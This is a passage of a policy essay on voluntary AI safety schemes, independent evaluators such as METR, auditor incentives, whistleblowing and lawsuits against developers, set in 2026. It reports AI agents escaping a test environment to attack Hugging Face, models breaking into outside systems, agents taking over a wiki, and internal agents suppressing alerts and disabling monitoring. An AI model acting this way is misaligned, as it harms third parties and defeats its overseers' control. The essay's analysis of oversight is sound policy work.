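It soon became harder for developers to treat the new process as optional. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, but in effect it removed the model from public access altogether. The controls did not last, and by November Anthropic was offering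 newer versions of Fable to the public.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It said it had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law. It reasons that a company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market will agree to delay its own if asked. It adds that the administration has pressured other companies to join. It worries that a president could use such power against companies he dislikes, and notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to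 label the company a supply chain risk. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion. It called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice and said that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it.

Legal writers have been more sceptical. According to an article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and courts would quickly stop it from trying. Another Just Security article interprets the order as rejecting an "FDA for AI" while creating the kind of test a future licensing law would need.

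Both sides can be right. A court might well protect a developer that refused, but only after a lawsuit, and few companies would sue the government to avoid a 12-day wait like OpenAI's, especially if they hope to sell to it. OpenAI's earlier agreement also helps to separate what pressure achieved from what the company would have done anyway. The company had long been willing to let the government test its models, but it had not planned to delay a launch.

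The administration finalised the framework behind the order in early August, but the White House official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders therefore could not establish, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether a developer may also share a model with a foreign government. The secrecy is a matter of fact, but Conner's criticism is not independent of the Center for American Progress article, which he also wrote.

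Secrecy can discourage disclosure as well as weaken democratic control. In the incentive model, a charge for staying out leads developers to join, and it works best if they know what triggers it. Developers could conclude from the export controls on Anthropic that they should consult the government before a launch. They could also conclude that they should say less about what their models can do, since Anthropic itself had announced Mythos's hacking abilities. A published rule that early consultation would spare developers sudden restrictions would encourage them to consult. Without such a rule, each company has to guess whether consulting would protect it.

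### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement.

The four promises were to:

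- adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- give the staff who oversee models enough authority to stop them from hacking into other systems
- submit to assessment by an outside auditor
- have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them from the White House statement:

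| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is keeping its promises |

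None of these dates had arrived by early December. The wording will make most of them easy to meet. Each company must hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also agreed only to aim to hold a board meeting in January. The companies and the government have not fully defined which "key areas" the internal controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

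Only one of the five items requires the company to announce anything, and it need only announce a plan. None sets a date for giving an auditor's findings to the government or the public. The board committee will see how well the company is complying, which could change how the company behaves, but outsiders would learn nothing unless the company chose to publish the results.

Even so, the commitment may get auditors into companies before January 2028, when Illinois will begin requiring yearly outside audits. A company that gets used to an auditor in 2027 may find the legal duty less of a burden, and legislators could learn from the audits what an auditor can usefully examine. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start rather than the only thing the companies would ever do.

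The companies had reasons to sign the accord that had little to do with rewards. Several AI models had recently broken into outside systems, including an OpenAI model that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Trump opposed new federal legislation, and the accord served as a substitute for it. By signing, a company could respond to public alarm and support the president's preferred alternative to regulation, and it faced no penalty for breaking its promises.

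The task force has also asked developers for information directly. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* links its first action, in October, to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

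That is nearly the opposite of the pilots' program, which gets reports by promising leniency. Threats can work if officials are likely to learn about an incident anyway, as they would if a model had filed forms with their own department, but they work badly for incidents that only the developer has seen, which are the ones a registry would most want reported.

### Who joined what

The leading developers' choices differ enough between schemes to give some idea of their motives. The table omits the executive order because the administration has not published a list of participants.

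| Company | Hiroshima report | EU code, first signers | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 2025, apparently 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 2025 | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Pledged, not filed | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
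| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined every scheme, so it is hard to tell from their choices which reward or threat moved them. Meta's choices are more informative. It declined to join the Hiroshima register, which offered recognition, and the EU code, which offered an easier way to comply. It signed the Joint Commitment after its chief executive met the president at the White House. Nvidia made the same choices, although it had less reason to sign the EU code because it is mainly a chip maker.

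Meta may have joined the Joint Commitment because it feared offending the president, or because the commitment required the least of it. The Joint Commitment is the only one of the three schemes that does not require a company to hand over or publish a substantive account of its safety practices. The first audits will help to separate these explanations. If Meta joined because little was required, its commitment should weaken once an auditor finds something expensive to fix.

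Microsoft and Amazon both do a great deal of business with the federal government, yet neither is among the six signers. This complicates the explanation that companies signed out of fear. Either refusing was less dangerous than it looked, or nobody pressed these two hard to sign.

Across the four schemes, companies seem to have taken part more because refusing looked risky than because of the official rewards. The recognition that comes with a Hiroshima report mostly attracted companies that already published similar material and small firms that wanted to be noticed. The EU's offer of simpler compliance was valuable only because a law backed it. Under the executive order, the lesson of Fable gave companies a stronger reason to take part than anything in the order's text. This matters for designing a registry because pressure can make a company take part without making it candid. The EU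 combines pressure with the power to check and fine companies, while the Joint Commitment has neither.

The newest voluntary scheme, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has no more force than the earlier ones. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines.

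Who receives the information matters as much as who provides it. The Hiroshima reports are public but contain little that is new. The EU's model reports, the American government's test results and the incident reports to the task force are probably far more revealing, but officials keep them confidential. They have good reasons, since a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws would help attackers. But customers, investors and rival developers cannot judge a company on results they never see, so the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described does not apply. Acting on the results is left to officials, who may be slow, overworked or friendly with the company.

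Governments could publish more without revealing secrets. An agency could list each model it has tested, the dates of its access and the kinds of danger it looked for, while keeping the results confidential. The public would then know when a developer had released a powerful model without any government test, much as people can use a clinical trial register to find trials whose results were never published.

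## Can anyone check what a developer reports?

When officials keep a developer's filings confidential, everyone else has to rely on whoever checked them. In the incentive model, no reward or sanction can make honesty the better choice for a developer if nobody checks its reports.

A checker has to establish whether the report is true, whether it is complete, and whether it covers every relevant model, including those that only the developer's own staff use. If a developer filed accurate results for nine tests but left out a tenth, and did not mention a stronger model that its engineers use every day, a checker who only reran the nine tests would not detect either omission.

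### Why omissions are the hardest to find

If a developer reports something false, a checker has a claim to test. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report summarised a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Many safety claims are too vague to test this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If a developer writes that a risk is "low", a checker can only judge whether the evidence supports that.

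If a developer leaves an incident out of its report, a checker has no statement to examine and has to search the developer's records for the incident. The developer may not know it is there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a case. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

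Anthropic had announced the first three incidents voluntarily, so it probably wasn't hiding the fourth. It found the fourth because an outsider was about to look at the records. A blog post about the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions another gap that Anthropic had overlooked, an eleven-month lapse in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

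Other omissions may be deliberate. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for months, without disclosing it, that its AI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. A checker with access to the company's incident log might have found this quickly, but one limited to its published documents had no reason to ask about a wiki.

A developer can also be candid about some failures while leaving out worse ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reproduces section headings from the August report, including one on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic could easily have kept that to itself, so its decision to include it is some evidence of good faith, but not proof that the report is complete.

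Models in internal use raise the third question. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered an internal model, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model. But the report described the company's models as of 15 July and came out a month later, so it did not cover any model Anthropic began using in between.

Auditors who check compliance may have little to examine. Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had fully followed such a framework without learning anything about its most capable model.

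### What each level of access allows

| What the checker can use | Is the report true? | Is it complete? | Does it cover every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Can spot contradictions | Can spot a missing item that the developer had promised | Cannot tell |
| Testing through the normal interface | Can run similar capability tests | Cannot tell | Sees only the models on offer |
| Private reports and written answers | Can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Can see what the public version left out | Sees only the models that the developer names |
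| Internal records and staff | Can check most factual claims | Can search, but not read everything | Can tell, if the records include every large training run |

METR worked with Anthropic at several of these levels in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, using an interface that passes requests to the model. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, so the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model roughly in line with the existing trend, relying partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

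By September, METR was getting more information from Anthropic than from its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model, and used those tests to supplement what Anthropic had provided. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR (2026) warned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own risk thresholds, so the evaluation did not confirm that the model met the company's safety policy.

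Written answers can still be useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such answers prove little by themselves, but a company that hides a problem when asked about it directly has told a lie that someone may later expose.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR (2026) had already recommended that evaluators review a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at its public release, and this access suits that kind of review. Regular reviews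 can also cover models that are never released to the public.

Even with this much access, six people each reading one transcript a second around the clock would need about two and a half years to get through 481 million. They therefore have to use software, take samples and ask staff where to look. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

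Findings also go out of date. Over the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported weaknesses. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

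### METR reads the private version

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are the best public example of what a checker adds. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The METR team made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

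METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is much less reassuring than "low" suggests, because each new model is more capable than the last, so limited capabilities will offer less protection.

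The public version left out examples that METR could read in the internal one. Those examples led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still doesn't know what the examples were, but it knows they reflected badly on the monitoring, and only someone who had read both versions could have reported that. METR could not have found an incident that was missing from both versions.

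METR had much deeper access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions, which differed here too. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was probably accurate, but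 it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

The deeper access also gave METR more material that it could not publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

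Anthropic argues for redacting some evidence because it would help attackers and some because it is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong, but the second is weaker because almost anything about how a frontier model works is valuable to a rival, and Anthropic decides what to cut. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to let other experts see it. A registry could hold the unredacted version and have its officials, or a panel of outside experts, rule on disputed redactions.

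In its earlier review of the February report, METR similarly agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. A registry that recorded only whether the checker agreed with the developer would have entered "yes" all three times and left out most of what METR wrote.

### Who picks and pays the checker

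A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment may help explain why outside certification had mixed results with American polluters, who chose their own certifiers.

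Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR evaluated Anthropic's models in September under unpaid agreements, so it had no paying client to please. But Anthropic still chose METR and controls its access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has none of a bank regulator's power, and that the independence rules for accountants would probably force it to step aside.

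METR's published criticisms count against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. But none of those reviews forced the company to delay a model or spend heavily, so nobody knows what would happen to METR's access if one did. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might also leave few people who know enough to do the work. A government could keep the experts and change who controls them, by assigning evaluators itself and making access a condition of registration. (Anthropic's report also contains a review by its own model, Claude, which is no substitute for an independent one.)

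Under the White House accord, by contrast, the companies themselves engage the auditors that they must have in place by 31 December.

### Why bounties for violations can fail

A government that pays those who check developers also has to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the law requires AI companies to use private regulators.

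Each regulator first chooses to be careful or lax. A careful regulator spends 1 on better tools and staff and has a good chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax one spends nothing and catches none. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to develop safely. Some always do, some never do, and some do only if the regulator is careful.

The companies race each other in pairs. Acting safely costs a company 1 and slows it down. An unsafe company usually wins, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, the regulator forces it to slow down.

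The numbers in this example are invented, except for the two costs of 1. Suppose the prize works out at 20 a month for a safe winner and 30 for an unsafe one, because the unsafe developer finishes one and a half times as fast. Unsafe development ends in disaster half the time, so its prize is worth 15 a month on average.

Two safe companies each win half the time and earn 10 − 1 = 9. If only one abandons safety, it earns 15, and the other then does better by abandoning safety too. They end up with 7.5 each, less than if both had stayed safe.

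Now suppose a careful regulator catches 80 percent of unsafe companies and stops them, so they earn nothing. A company that abandons safety while its rival stays safe then earns a fifth of 15 on average, or 3, so it prefers to stay safe and earn 9. In this example, the regulator has to catch more than 40 percent of unsafe companies for staying safe to earn more.

The government offers the regulator 3 for each company, in one of three ways. The table shows what the regulator earns if companies behave safely when it is careful and unsafely when it is lax.

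| How the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A bounty of 3 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| A fee of 3, withheld if the regulator missed an unsafe company | 2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful regulator deters companies from committing violations. With nobody to catch, the regulator earns no bounties to cover the 1 it spent. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. This makes bounties worth pursuing again, and the cycle repeats. Bova and colleagues recommend the third kind of payment, which they call "vigilant incentives", because it pays regulators for deterring violations as well as for catching them.

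They also warn that generous payments can lead to overregulation, in which regulators slow companies down when the risk is low. They would accept overregulation only where an accident would do great harm to outsiders. A safety registry would be for catastrophic risks of this kind, but people disagree widely about how likely those risks are.

Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what the regulator missed. In the table, it always does. If it discovered only one miss in five, a lax regulator would keep the fee four times out of five and earn 2.4 on average, more than the careful regulator's 2. For careful regulation to earn more in this example, the government has to discover more than a third of the misses. That could be hard in AI, where an overlooked danger may not become apparent until someone is hurt. The government would need its own skilled staff to recheck a sample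 of evaluations, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

The model also assumes 50 companies, 50 regulators and a government that can keep unchecked companies from deploying advanced AI. A voluntary registry can't block deployment, and only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model. The registry could still copy the payment rule. It could charge members a levy, use the money to pay evaluators, and withhold an evaluator's fee if a later incident or recheck revealed something the evaluator should have found.

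### One agency sets the standard and applies it

Government assessments also need outside review. Under Executive Order 14409 on early access to models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. The tests are classified, so independent researchers can't point out errors either.

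The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, as third-party assessors of AI developers. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

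The order also gives no public criteria for choosing its "trusted partners", and the Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish some.

The proposal would add time and cost to a review that lasts at most 30 days, though the Federation considers this manageable. A bigger weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds the centres. They would be well placed to resist pressure from a developer, but less able to tell the NSA that its standard was wrong. They would still be an improvement on having no second opinion.

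### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees know about tests and incidents that outside checkers would not think to ask about. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company. But the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

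A dispute at OpenAI shows why that could matter. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what information was involved.

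In an open letter, the three researchers gave a different account, saying that working with outside safety organisations was part of their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

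More details came out on 22 October. According to EconoTimes, the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved messaging app but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

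Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not described the information and the messages may no longer exist. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since the researchers may have broken a rule about how to share information while telling METR things it had good reason to know. OpenAI needs such rules because its safety staff handle material that could help attackers or rivals. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks in 2024, both of whom had worked on safety.

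The dismissals could make checking harder whichever account is right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about them has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who aren't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. An evaluator facing hundreds of millions of records needs those employees to say where to look.

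A registry could require each member to agree in advance on which subjects its staff may discuss with evaluators and through which channels, and to promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the list of people employees can safely report to. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and those contracts would be a natural place for such rules.

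## What can be done about developers that break their word or stay out?

Checks only discourage shirking if failing one leads to a penalty. A registry could expel a member that fails, taking away its badge, liability protection or lighter inspections. Expulsion can't be used against a developer that never joined, so governments need other ways to put pressure on outsiders.

### Naming, demoting and expelling members

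Publicity is the easiest sanction to impose. Watchdog groups already use it on AI developers, but it has not always worked. Mistral still had not published a safety framework more than a year after the deadline it accepted at the Seoul summit.

Criticism from peers may hurt more. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission studied how other industries police themselves. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) cites research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. That research credited pressure from executives of leading companies at industry meetings more than the trade association's power to expel members. But members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, so this pressure had little measurable effect.

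An agency can also take back the reward or expel the member, but the EPA and OSHA were both reluctant to do so. Expulsion would be especially awkward in AI. If a registry covered five frontier developers and expelled one, it would lose its information on a fifth of the field, and probably on the developer that most needed watching. The registry could instead suspend the member's benefits but still require it to report, provided that members agreed to this when they joined.

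### Suing over false promises

A company that joins a voluntary program and then lies about it may break consumer-protection law. The clearest record comes from Privacy Shield, which let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly certified that they followed certain privacy rules. Joining was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held companies to the rules once they claimed to take part. The FTC brought dozens of cases under Privacy Shield, after 39 under an earlier version of the scheme, according to Arent Fox's *FTC and 3 Companies Settle Enforcement Charges Regarding False Privacy Shield Claims*.

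Many of these cases were easy to prove because officials could compare a company's website with the list of participants. The FTC found that SecurTest had started an application in 2017 and never finished it, but its website listed it as a participant. Other companies kept claiming membership after their certificates had lapsed. Proving that an AI developer had left out an alarming test result would be much harder.

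The penalties were light. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the FTC reported no fine in the first three Privacy Shield settlements, although the companies had to accept monitoring and keep records. In one order, the FTC went further and required EmpiriStat, which had let its certificate lapse, to keep applying the framework's protections, as the National Law Review reported.

State governments have begun to sue AI developers over their public statements about safety. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored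 or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed technical and independent reports.

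Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Eight more states began coordinated suits in October, according to Kampmark's *Defective Products* (2026). These cases mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's own page on parental controls. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* doubts that all of the state's legal theories will survive in court.

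Once a developer sells shares to the public, investors who lose money can also sue under securities law over a materially false statement in its registration documents, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This law is meant to protect investors, so a safety failure that never affects the share price gives them no claim.

Lawsuits over false statements have two weaknesses as a sanction. A promise has to be specific before anyone can prove it false, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages vague promises. Plaintiffs can also use honest disclosures against a developer, as well as false ones. Boone reports that California's complaint also cites OpenAI's announcement that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026),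 which four nonprofits filed against five developers in November, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that there is a roughly 25 percent chance AI will go "really, really badly".

Developers have a reason to disclose less, because plaintiffs can use what they disclose against them. A registry could reduce this problem if the law barred plaintiffs from using honest filings as evidence but kept developers liable for the underlying conduct and for any lies in the filings. The pilots' reporting program works in a similar way.

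A government can also put the promise in a binding agreement, which it can enforce without proving that the company deceived anyone. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with California that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

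### Can a promise set the standard of care?

A plaintiff suing for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already matter in such cases, because courts consider customs and standards when deciding what care was reasonable.

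A company can follow common practice and still be negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, AI developers that weakened their safety promises together could still be negligent.

Unlike most other penalties, this argument also works against developers that never joined or promised anything. If most frontier developers ran a cheap test for a serious danger and one did not, an injured person could point to the others as evidence of what was reasonable.

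But it is uncertain how courts will apply this reasoning to frontier AI. American courts often accept a company's own safety rules as evidence, but they seldom treat breaking those rules as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. A negligence suit also requires an injured party, and a developer that hides a near miss has usually injured nobody, so negligence liability does little to enforce the disclosures that would be most useful to a registry.

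### A race with a choice to commit

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use game theory to argue for punishing developers that take risks only if they had promised to be safe. Governments could instead punish every developer that takes risks, whether or not it made a promise.

As in Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators, two companies race, and one that cuts corners saves money and moves faster but risks losing its gains in a disaster. Suppose it moves one and a half times as fast. The best outcome for the two companies then depends on the chance of disaster:

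- Below 33 percent, they earn more on average if both take risks.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if both were safe, but competition pushes them towards risk.
- Above 78 percent, competition favours safety without any punishment.

The first boundary comes from comparing two risky companies with two safe ones. Over the same period, the risky pair wins 1.5 times as many prizes but keeps only the share that escapes disaster. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the risky pair earns 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as the safe pair, and at 50 percent it earns 0.75 times as much. If risky companies are s times as fast as safe ones, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

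Before the race, each company can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Behaviour in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, and punishes a rival that cheats; otherwise risky |
| Non-punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, but never punishes; otherwise risky |
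| Cheat | Yes | Risky |
| Open risk-taker | No | Risky |
| Safe loner | No | Safe |

In one version of Han and colleagues' model, a company that punishes a cheating rival slows both the rival and itself. In another, an outside institution does the punishing, so only the cheat is slowed. The researchers calculate how common each strategy becomes among 100 companies that tend to copy whichever ones are doing well.

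When punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher, open risk-takers dominated at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and safe loners above that. Punishing all risk-taking, whether or not a company had promised anything, made companies too cautious at low risk. When punishment placed a heavy burden on the punisher, this approach left a lot of risk-taking in the middle range. Adding commitments reduced that risk-taking, although some cheats survived. Punishment by an institution gave similar results.

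In the model's middle range, refusing to commit gives a company no advantage because a rival willing to commit will also take risks if the company refuses. Several developers have similar conditions in their real safety policies. But if companies acted on them in reality, the public would be exposed to two reckless companies.

The model also assumes that there are only two companies, the race is short, and each company can see when the other cuts corners on safety. The last assumption is doubtful, since OpenAI itself learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days later. Slowing a rival down may also be illegal. The oil spill commission warned that companies policing each other's safety would need assurances about antitrust law.

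A more serious problem is that a disaster in the model hurts only the company that caused it. In the time a safe pair takes to finish one race, a risky pair finishes 1.5. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the risky pair earns a fifth of a prize more than the safe pair but causes an average of 0.3 disasters. If each disaster cost the public more than two thirds of a prize, the public would lose more than the companies gained. The case for sparing open risk-takers is therefore weak for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

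### Closing the escape route

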